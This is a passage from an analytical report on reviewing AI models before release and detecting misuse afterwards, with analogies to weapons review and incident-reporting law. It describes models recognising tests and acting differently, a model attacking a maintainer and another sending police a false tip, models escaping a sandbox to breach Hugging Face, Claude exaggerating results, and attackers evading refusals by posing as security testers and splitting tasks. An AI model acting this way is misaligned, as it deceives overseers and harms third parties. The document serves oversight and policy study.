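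Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret when the model may know it is being tested. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replays of the July incident, but Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement may come from the model's greater awareness that it might be in a test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the findings. The institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

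Suppose Model A handles 1,000 simulated email tasks without leaking a secret. The team could normally be 95% confident that it leaks secrets in fewer than about 0.3% of such tasks. But if the model recognised 900 of the tasks as tests, and behaved well only for that reason, the team would have just 100 tasks' worth of evidence about real use, and the limit would rise to about 3%. The team can't be sure how many tasks the model recognised, because its reasoning may not show when it suspects a test.

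The team can make the tasks more realistic by basing them on real requests, and can report results separately for tasks where the model mentioned a test. It should not dismiss bad behaviour because the model called the situation fake. Mythos 5 often wrongly said that the maintainer it was attacking was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model correctly recognises a simulation.

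This problem affects the 55% score less. A model that recognised the hazardous test might deliberately do worse, but recognising it would not give the model knowledge or skill it lacked. The team can therefore rely on the finding that Model A crossed the threshold, while giving much less weight to a clean record on the email tasks.

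## Deciding on release and attaching conditions

With extra training and two tools, Model A scored 55% on the hazardous test, above the 50% threshold. It leaked nothing in 1,000 simulated email tasks, although it may have recognised many of them as tests. Suppose the team also sent 3,000 dangerous requests to the version meant for the public, with its filters on, and got no usable answers. The team now has to use these results to advise the developer, who has to decide whether to follow the advice.

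### Release, conditions, delay or refusal

Weapons reviewers can do more than approve or reject a weapon. According to the ICRC, if a weapons project fails its legal review in Sweden, the country's rules require the reviewers to urge a design change, a different weapon or limits on how troops use the weapon. The team reviewing Model A has similar options, and it should write down beforehand which results would lead to which advice.

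| What the tests find | Advice |
|---|---|
| The fully trained version with tools scores 34% or less, and nothing else looks serious | Release |
| It scores more than 34%, but the safeguards on the hosted version hold | Release as a hosted model, with conditions |
| The safeguards fail, or the team runs out of time to test them | Delay |
| It scores more than 34%, and the developer wants to publish the weights | Refuse publication |

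The decision can therefore depend on how the model is released. Model A's filters held up, so the team can support a hosted release with conditions. The team can't support publishing the weights, because users could then run the model without the filters.

A delay needs a stated condition for ending it. For example, the team might say that it will support release once a repaired filter withstands another 3,000 requests. Without such a test, the developer can't plan, and the delay will probably last until someone gets impatient.

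### How a condition reaches the user

An army can turn a condition such as the rockets' 200-metre limit into training and orders. Most of the review bodies that the ICRC describes belong to the defence ministry, which also issues the handling instructions for weapons, so the ministry can add a condition to those instructions itself. In the Netherlands, where Boulanin and Verbruggen found conditions on nearly every approval, all the armed forces must obey them.

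A developer has no such command over the public. It can put rules in its terms of use, but few people will read them. The worst penalty it can impose by itself is usually to close an account, and the user can often open another.

A developer that hosts its model has one advantage over an army. It can filter every request before the model answers, while nothing physically stops a crew from firing a rocket 100 metres from a school. A good filter may enforce a narrow rule more reliably than an order, as long as requests still pass through the developer's computers.

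| Condition | Who enforces it | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen users first | The developer, by approving accounts | Anyone can download the model |
| Limits on tools or fine-tuning | The developer | Users add their own tools and training |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer | Users can leave them out |
| Account checks | The developer, perhaps with an identity-checking firm | Users need no account |
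| Expiry date | The developer, or a regulator that can order a withdrawal | Old copies keep working |

None of these conditions holds once the developer publishes the model's weights. Trained refusals come with the weights, but a skilled user can remove them cheaply. *Deep Ignorance* showed that gaps left by filtering the training data last longer, though giving the model a web browser can fill some of them. The developer can also forbid certain uses in the licence, which companies with lawyers will probably obey but criminals won't.

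### Chosen users first

Anthropic released its most capable models in stages in 2026. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of network defenders and providers of critical software through Project Glasswing. About 150 organisations took part and reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with filters. The Glasswing partners got the same underlying model without the cyber filters, as Claude Mythos 5.

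The first stage helped defenders, who could start repairing those flaws before the public had a model that could find them. The trusted partners in the American executive order would get early access for the same reason. There is less evidence that limiting a model to a closed group prevents unauthorised access. According to a headline in the trade publication VKTR, an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" days after its launch.

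A reviewer also learns little from vetted organisations about how everyone else will use a model. If 150 organisations each sent Model A 1,000 requests a day, they would send a million in about a week. A million requests from ordinary users would include, on average, one example of the harmful use that nobody foresaw, but vetted organisations are unlikely to try it. The first stage would be more informative if it also included a few thousand ordinary customers and some people the developer pays to misuse the model.

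### Filters

Fable 5's filters are classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. At launch, when a classifier detected such a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the system notified the user.

Anthropic published evidence from several tests at launch. In its own tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, although nobody was trying to evade them. In a programme that offered rewards for success, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to evade the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets round them for a wide range of requests. One outside partner tried harmful cyber requests both plainly and with 30 publicly known tricks, and Fable 5 complied with none. However, Britain's AI Security Institute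 made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

These are good results, but 1,000 hours is not long. If 10,000 people each spend an hour attacking a filter on launch day, they will spend ten times as long. Amazon's researchers found their bypass within three days of launch, although it turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

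The Amazon bypass is consistent with the earlier tests, because a narrow bypass, which works on a few requests, is much easier to find than a universal one, which works on most. A reviewer should therefore report the two kinds separately. The developer can probably tolerate some narrow bypasses if it can find and close them quickly.

Filters also inconvenience honest users. Anthropic said that Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. If Model A's filters interrupted 5% of its requests, they would interrupt 5 million a day, nearly all of them harmless. They might still miss the one-in-a-million harmful use, since their developers didn't know to look for it.

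### Limits on tools and fine-tuning

A developer that runs a fine-tuning service can cap the amount of training and reject suspicious data. In the *TamperBench* experiments, defences worked unevenly under such limits, so Model A's developer should still test each customer's version before the customer can use it.

Limits on tools mostly protect against accidents. If the developer holds back Model A's email tool, a small business is less likely to connect the model to its inbox and leak customers' details. But a fraudster can still paste the model's text into an email by hand, or write a short program to send it. The team can measure how effective the limit is by repeating its tests with tools that a competent user could build in a day.

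### Account checks and expiry dates

Organisations that want Mythos 5.2, the version of Anthropic's latest model with fewer safeguards, have to apply through Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences. An application lets the developer check that a laboratory exists and has a good reason to request access. It is less useful for identifying who at the laboratory is using the model or detecting a stolen password.

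The June export-control letter barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off every customer because it had no reliable way to check nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded that companies now need to consider whether they should have controls to check users' nationality (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). A developer that plans to rely on a nationality restriction should build the check before launch.

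Reviewers can test account checks by submitting, for example, 100 applications from invented laboratories, with the consent of the developer's management but without warning the staff who read them. If the staff rejected all 100, the reviewers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of similar fakes would get through.

An expiry date makes an approval lapse unless the reviewers renew it. Dutch weapons reviewers can already require a second review after a fixed period. For a hosted model, the developer can enforce the date by switching off access, and anyone can check by sending the model a request after the date has passed. Switching off access is technically easy. Anthropic received the June letter at 5:21 pm and announced the shutdown the same day.

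Expiry dates seem more credible for a new feature, such as Model A's email tool, than for the whole model. Few people will depend on the feature in its first weeks, so the developer would lose less by withdrawing it if a review ran late. The developer seems less likely to withdraw a product that millions of customers already use.

### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

Anthropic recently delayed some launches because it thought one of its conditions for release, its misuse filters, was not ready. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on slowing AI development published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until the filters improved (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the filters "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson (2026),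 *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Johnson's article conflates this pause, which applies to finished models, with Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, so that model doesn't exist yet. Amodei also disclosed that the company had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

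Anthropic is using the weeks before January partly to improve security. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 employees to safety and security work, fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft. Security matters for every condition on a hosted model because anyone who steals the weights can ignore all the conditions.

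A reviewer would hope to see a release pause like this one, and Amodei called such delays costly. But Anthropic chose the standard its filters must meet, and it will apparently also decide when they meet it. To judge the pause, outsiders would need to know how often the filters failed and what failure rate would be low enough to end the pause. Three outside organisations, METR, SecureBio and Accenture, may be able to check, because they now have staff inside the company with "employee-like access".

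As its fourth measure, Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that aims to make future models more capable. A developer's own researchers can use a new model long before the public does, including to help build its successor, so a review that finishes just before public release can come too late. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

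In fourteen days, ten of them working days, the team's five specialists could read 2,000 answers, which isn't enough for the 3,000-request test of Model A's safeguards. In 60 days, with about 43 working days, they could run the whole test, let the developer make repairs and run it again. Two weeks is probably long enough to notice an obvious fault, but they could easily miss a rare one.

Critics have mostly asked whether the wait would slow AI development as a whole. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays were not longer because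 researchers kept working with the previous AI system, which was only slightly worse.

Those figures depend on a speculative forecast, but the reason behind them is convincing. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction and argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. Whatever a reviewer thinks of that argument, the wait has some use, because it gives testers time to work even if it barely slows the field.

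### The expected harm from Model A

To compare a hosted release with publishing the weights, the team can estimate the expected harm from each:

> Expected harm = chance that a serious harmful use appears × harm per month × months until someone stops it

Suppose a serious harmful use of Model A has a 10% chance of appearing and would do harm *h* each month. If the model is hosted, the developer corrects the problem after one month. If the weights are public, nobody can recall them, and the team counts the harm over 24 months.

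| Form of release | Calculation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 0.1 × *h* × 1 | 0.1*h* |
| Published weights | 0.1 × *h* × 24 | 2.4*h* |

Publishing the weights comes out 24 times worse. The ratio would be the same if the chance were 1% or 50%, because the two options differ only in how long the harm lasts. The case for hosting depends heavily on finding misuse quickly. If the developer took six months to notice and correct the problem, the hosted figure would rise to 0.6*h* and publication would be only four times worse.

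The 24 months are also a guess. Defenders might learn to block the harmful use sooner, or people might still be running old copies after five years.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation leaves out the benefits of open weights. Hossain and colleagues could test 21 models for tampering because they could download them. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own network and use it to search the hospital's software for flaws without sending the code to anyone. Smaller companies can build products on such a model without depending on a competitor's prices.

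Users who have downloaded a model's weights also keep their access if the developer or a government shuts down the hosted service. The June suspension lasted 19 days, according to *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026). A security team that relied on Fable 5 had to find an alternative in the meantime.

Benefits of this size can reverse the choice. Suppose *h* is $10 million a month. Publishing the weights then adds 2.3*h*, or $23 million, to the expected harm. If public weights are worth $1 million a month more to researchers, defenders and businesses than a hosted model, the extra benefit over the same 24 months is $24 million, and publishing is slightly better. If the chance of a serious harmful use is 20% instead of 10%, the added harm doubles to $46 million, and hosting is clearly better. Nobody can estimate such a chance precisely enough to tell 10% from 20%.

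If criminals could do 80% of the same harm with an existing open-weight model, publishing Model A would add only $4.6 million of expected harm. But the calculation uses the same chance and monthly harm for both forms of release. Downloaded copies have no filters, which would raise both figures, although fewer people have the hardware to run them.

Releasing the hosted version first can improve the estimate. If 100 of 1,000 models like Model A had a serious harmful use, and nine months of hosted service revealed it in 60 of them, 940 models would have a clean record. Of those, 40, or about 4.3%, would still have a serious harmful use that nobody had found. For a model with a clean record, the expected harm from publishing its weights would therefore fall from 2.4*h* to about 1.0*h*. This is a good argument for staged release, but hosted use can't reveal everything people will do once the filters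 are gone.

The formula works worst for catastrophes. It assumes that harm continues at a steady rate until someone stops it, as fraud might. If a user of the hosted model released a dangerous virus in the first week, correcting the model after a month would not undo the release. An average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. With published weights, there is a 90% chance of no serious harm and a 10% chance of 24*h*, and a reviewer may reasonably worry more about the 24*h* than the average of 2.4*h* suggests.

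### Advice on Model A

Based on these results, the team should advise the developer to release the hosted version of Model A in month 0, with filters on the hazardous subject. Researchers with a good reason to work on that subject could apply for access without the filters. The approval should not cover the fine-tuning service in month 2 or the browser and email tools in month 5 until the developer shows that the filters still work with each.

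The team should advise against publishing the weights, because Model A crossed the threshold the team had set for a rare and very severe harm, and none of the conditions would hold once the weights were public. The expected-harm calculation doesn't settle the question, since it slightly favoured publication under one reasonable set of figures and is least reliable for harms of this kind.

Two developments before month 9 could change this advice. The developer might remove enough dangerous knowledge that a fully trained version with tools scored 34% or less. Or someone else might publish an equally capable model, so that Model A's weights would add little to what attackers already had. The second would be a weaker reason to change the advice, because a developer could use the same excuse for every release.

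The developer can publish the weights anyway, because the outside team has no legal power to stop it. But the team's agreement lets it publish a summary, so customers and regulators would at least know that the team had advised against releasing the weights.

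## Finding harmful uses after release

### What a clean test can show

The outside team sent 3,000 dangerous requests to the public version of Model A and got no usable answers. Suppose the developer extends the test to 10,000 attempts at misuse, and they all fail. If the true success rate were *p*, the chance of all 10,000 failing would be (1 − *p*)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that.

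Model A gets 100 million requests a day. If one in 10,000 of them is an attempt at the same kind of misuse, people make 10,000 attempts a day, and up to three of those could succeed without contradicting the clean result. That could add up to about 800 successes by month 9. The true number could also be zero, because the test only rules out higher rates.

More testing lowers the limit slowly. To get it down to one success a month, the developer would need about 900,000 attempts without the safeguards failing. The team's specialists would need about 18 years to read the results at 200 answers a day.

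The calculation also holds only if users try roughly what the testers tried. The testers did not include Model A's unforeseen harmful use, so the filters might let through all of the roughly 100 daily requests for that use without changing the test result. Weapons testers made a milder version of this mistake when they dropped bomblets on flat gravel and expected similar results in villages.

### Who could notice

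While Model A is hosted, its developer has every request on its own computers. But staff who read requests at random would rarely come across the harmful use, and might not recognise it if they did.

A classifier would help once the developer knew roughly what to look for. Suppose it catches 80 of the 100 harmful requests and wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000. It would then flag about 100,000 harmless requests a day, or 1,250 for every harmful one it caught. Counting flags by account works much better. If 20 accounts send all the harmful requests, each gets about four flags a day, while someone who sends ten ordinary requests a day gets about one flag every 100 days.

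A developer can see conversations but often can't see what people do afterwards. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a user who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later had it edit status reports. OpenAI learned only from these reports that Chinese law enforcement appeared to have gone ahead with the campaign without using the model.

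Outside researchers rely on evidence that careless criminals leave in public. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation* (Lautman, 2026) reports that in July 2026, investigators at INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that a Russian influence network had been paying for ChatGPT and Claude. Other researchers found records of Claude sessions in folders that a hacker targeting South Korean banks had left publicly accessible.

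Victims often notice first, though they may not know that an AI model was involved or whose it was. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they took more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its internal testing. Yet OpenAI was running the models on its own systems, where monitoring should be easiest. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out.

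Police usually need a complaint before they investigate, and even then they may not realise that a model was involved. In October, Anthropic disclosed that during a test, a Claude model had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

For Model A, publishing the weights in month 9 would change what each of these people can find out:

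| Who might notice | Hosted model | Downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests, answers and account details | Nothing, unless someone gets in touch |
| Outside researchers | Public traces of misuse, and how the current version responds to tests | Public traces, plus the model itself and altered versions that people post online |
| Victims | The harm, but often not the model behind it | The same, with no developer who can check its logs |
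| Readers of incident reports | Whatever the developer knows and has to report | Very little, since the developer has no logs to report from |
| Police | Account records that they can request from the developer | Whatever is on a suspect's own computer |

Open weights let outside researchers study a suspicious answer without asking the developer for access, but this helps only after they learn of the misuse.

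### What monitoring costs in privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and unfinished business deals. The classifier described above would flag 100,000 harmless requests a day. If staff read every flagged request, they would see a great deal of private material to find 80 harmful requests.

The developer can reduce this loss of privacy by having software sort the flags first and letting staff open only accounts with several flags. It can also log which employee reads what, and publish how many accounts staff open. Even with these measures, users have to trust the company with the records, and some will stop asking about embarrassing symptoms if they think a stranger might read the question.

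Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. If the developer deletes them after 30 days, a thief or a nosy employee can take less, but an investigator can't trace a campaign that has been running for a year. A sensible compromise might be to delete most conversations quickly and keep those from accounts already under investigation, though that would still lose the early history of any account that nobody had suspected.

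### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

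The group got round Claude's training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and by splitting each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs, which the group connected to Claude through custom software. A reviewer who tested requests one at a time might well have found that Claude refused to attack a company, and would have missed this method.

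Anthropic noticed the campaign on its own because the attack was so prolonged and fast. At the peak, the group's software made several requests a second, far faster than anyone could type. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. It told the public in November, about two months after first detecting the campaign. It did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't work out how long it went unnoticed.

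The company had considered hacking before this. In June 2025 it had identified an earlier case in which a person directed Claude through a series of intrusions. It expected such abilities to grow, but was surprised by how quickly they did so at scale. It also found that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented passwords that didn't work, which slowed the attackers down.

This is a fairly good result for monitoring a hosted model, but Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, and almost all the evidence comes from Anthropic. The company's later reports cover many more cases. A catalogue entry for its September 2026 misuse report lists 37 of the labels Anthropic gives to groups it tracks.

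### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real women so that they appeared in bikinis or less clothing. Grok posted many of the results as public replies, and some showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

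The women whose photographs Grok edited saw the results, as did everyone else who followed the conversations, so finding this use did not require a sophisticated classifier. Journalists were reporting on it within days. X restricted Grok's image replies to paying users on 9 January 2026. On 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked the chatbot.

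The use was also foreseeable. xAI's rules for users already banned pornographic depictions of real people, and in August 2025 a journalist at The Verge had used the company's image tool to make topless videos of Taylor Swift. A reviewer starting from foreseeable misuse would surely have tested for it. Most of the harm occurred in the period of about two weeks between the first public complaints and the stronger restrictions.

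### The influence campaigns of 2026

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one run from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI uses the term "false front" because the operators hid behind organisations or journalists they had made up.

The Russian group ran a research organisation called the Social Research Center and employed people in Latin America who apparently didn't know who they were working for. The employees wrote most of the center's published material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

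But the group mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to its superiors. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that in most cases, OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to create campaign material. A filter for propaganda would have missed much of this activity, because a progress report to a manager looks harmless. The reports also helped expose the group. In one, the operators claimed that in May 2026 they had posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events featuring a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press.

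The Iranian group invented seven Western journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the earliest appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026. The public report therefore came about 15 months after the first known article. This is an upper limit on how long detection took, because OpenAI may have noticed the accounts well before October and the first articles may not have involved ChatGPT.

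OpenAI deserves some credit for connecting the evidence. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that fact-checkers had already caught some of the false stories, but the chats provided information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. The damage was harder to measure. OpenAI put the Russian operation in the second-highest category of a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, its highest rating for any operation it had disrupted, but warned that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with.

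Influence campaigns were a known use. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert campaigns in two and a half years, although its Preparedness Framework has no threshold for them.

In all three cases, someone could have named the broad kind of misuse before release. This does not show that unknown uses are rare, because developers build their monitoring around misuse they already know about, so those are the cases they find and publish. An unforeseen use that left no public pictures and no angry victims could go on for a long time without being reported.

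### What developers have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The law's text, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds of incident:

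- someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through one of a few listed causes
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count during a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

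New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. The time runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A developer therefore can't put off a report by keeping its investigation open. Anthropic investigated for ten days in 2025. If a developer did the same under the New York law, and had good reason to believe on the first day that a reportable incident had occurred, its report would be due a week before it finished investigating.

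The European rules cover more. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the AI Office's voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines for the first report. Developers who follow the code have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as theft of a model's weights, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

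| Rule | First report due | Who receives it | Must someone have come to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority | In three of the four categories |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | In three of the four categories |
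| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Usually, though a serious security breach also counts |

A short reporting deadline achieves little if developers have to report few incidents. Suppose Model A's unforeseen use is a new kind of fraud that takes $2,000 from each of 100 victims a day. It would cost people $73 million a year, but the developer would not have to report it to California or New York, because no single incident would come near $1 billion and fraud run by people isn't among the listed causes. The developer also would not have to report the theft of Model A's weights if nobody had yet been hurt.

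The American laws probably wouldn't have covered the three misuse cases either, since none is known to have killed anyone or done a billion dollars of damage. In Europe, the Grok images might have counted as serious harm to fundamental rights.

A required incident report can be short. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies as reportable, a "short and plain" description and whether the developer was using the model internally. New York requires the same four things, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Neither state's list includes how the developer found the problem, how long that took or whether the developer had tested for the problem before release.

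### Whether anyone reports, and what happens next

The Hugging Face break-in was the first prominent test of California's law. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

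Lawyers could argue about that threshold. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identifies the need to show a materially higher catastrophic risk as the main obstacle to requiring a report. Arnold and Llerena think OpenAI's models may have met the other parts of the deception category, since OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to elicit deception. They also object more broadly that a developer must know a great deal about an incident to tell whether reporting is mandatory, even though reports are meant to uncover such information.

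The OECD's monitor of AI incidents is open to the public, unlike reports to California, which the state exempts from its public records law. An AI-generated entry in the monitor, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classified the same break-in as an incident that disrupted critical infrastructure. That classification is debatable, and the OECD doesn't treat such entries as its official view.

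Some defend SB 53's narrow scope. The Office of Emergency Services says the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, and the governor's office says lawmakers designed it to be updated as threats change. A broader law could also produce so many trivial reports that serious ones are missed. But *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which once opposed the law, now wants it strengthened.

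Arnold and Llerena would require reports of surprising events, dangerous new abilities and security failures, even when nobody was harmed. To reduce the burden, they would let developers send many of these reports periodically and combine them anonymously. This approach seems to suit a general-purpose model better. In the Model A example, the developer would have to include the fraud in a periodic report as an unexpected use, however small each theft was.

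Voluntary disclosure has provided some of the missing information, but companies choose what to disclose. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the Hugging Face break-in. Mission Local reports that the groups agreed to look at no more than 18 days of events and not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation had worked. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. Reuters later linked its agents to the hijacking of a German website that month, which the company had not disclosed.

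Companies are also hard to compare. By July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped their test environments, and Meta later disclosed incidents of its own. The other companies may have had no incidents, missed them or kept quiet about them, so a company that monitors carefully and publishes what it finds may look worse than one that never checks.

Better evidence on the reporting laws should start to arrive in 2027. From 1 January, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed. The office must review developers' reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but SB 53 doesn't require it to investigate any report. Ziosi and colleagues, in their Carnegie report, want California to make sure enough information about serious incidents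 reaches the government. If the first summary lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether no serious incidents happened or the law's definition excluded them.

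## Deciding when to review again

The outside team's approval of Model A covers one version of the model, offered in one way, with one set of filters. The developer plans three large changes within nine months and will presumably make many smaller ones, so someone has to decide which changes require another review. States have written rules for deciding when a modified weapon must be reviewed again.

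### When a weapon goes back to the reviewers

The ICRC advises a new review when a state modifies a weapon it has already approved, including changes troops make in the field. It also advises one when new evidence appears about a weapon's performance or effects, even if the state has already bought the weapon. A change in the law is another reason, because joining a treaty can make an unmodified weapon illegal.

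Countries word these duties differently. Under Belgium's 2002 order, a weapon goes back to the reviewing commission "if new relevant information is made known". Norway's 2003 directive requires a reassessment "should circumstances at a later stage change significantly", and also directs reviewers to re-examine existing weapons when the country takes on new legal obligations.

The M85 bomblet shows why the wording matters. A Belgian-style clause would clearly cover the failure rates from Lebanon, since a rate of around 10% is relevant to anyone who approved the weapon assuming 1%. Under the Norwegian wording, a lawyer could argue that the M85 had always failed that often, so people had learned more about the circumstances but the circumstances hadn't changed. Norway's clause on new obligations would have reopened the case anyway once the country joined the 2008 ban.

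Both clauses depend on the information reaching the reviewers, and the office that bought a weapon has little reason to report problems with it. Norwegian and Swedish reviewers can therefore start a review on their own initiative. In Belgium, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the head of the defence ministry's legal department can reopen a case.

The Dutch option of requiring another review after a set time avoids this problem, because the review doesn't depend on anyone noticing a need for it. Reviewers can attach this condition to an individual opinion, so they can presumably set a short period for a weapon they know little about.

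### Software changes and learning systems

The most detailed rules for software come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which requires three senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons. A modified version needs a new approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets, or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. Only a change to the algorithms alters the weapon itself. If the navy moved an armed autonomous patrol boat from the open sea to a crowded harbour, it might need a new approval even if the boat had not changed.

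Smaller changes require less testing. After a system's initial operational tests, testers have to confirm, with automated tools where they can, that each further change has left the critical safety features intact. They also look for new "operating states", meaning conditions the system could not be in before, and run extra tests on each one. If the change affects how the system moves between states, they may have to test the whole system again.

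This part seems most worth copying for AI models, because it keeps the effort roughly proportional to the change. But a modified weapon does not need a new senior review if it stays within the scope of the old one, so the service that wants the weapon has a reason to request a broad approval at the start. The service also normally decides whether to submit the modified system, although a working group can advise it. In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

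Some AI systems continue to learn in service, so they change without anyone deciding to change them. Australia's 2024 guide would extend legal review of autonomous weapons across their whole life. Buchan disagrees, arguing that only a material change makes a weapon "new" under Article 36. In Buchan's examples, software that defends a state's own networks needs another review if the state modifies it to pursue attackers into their own networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel doesn't. Britain's stated policy is stricter, requiring further review after "any change in a systems' use or capability".

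Vestner and Borgesano suggest a test from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations. The test is close to Buchan's and requires a new review after "significant changes", but not after minor ones that leave the operational effects the same. They acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. For tools that change during a campaign, they think it may be enough for military lawyers to advise the commander on each operation.

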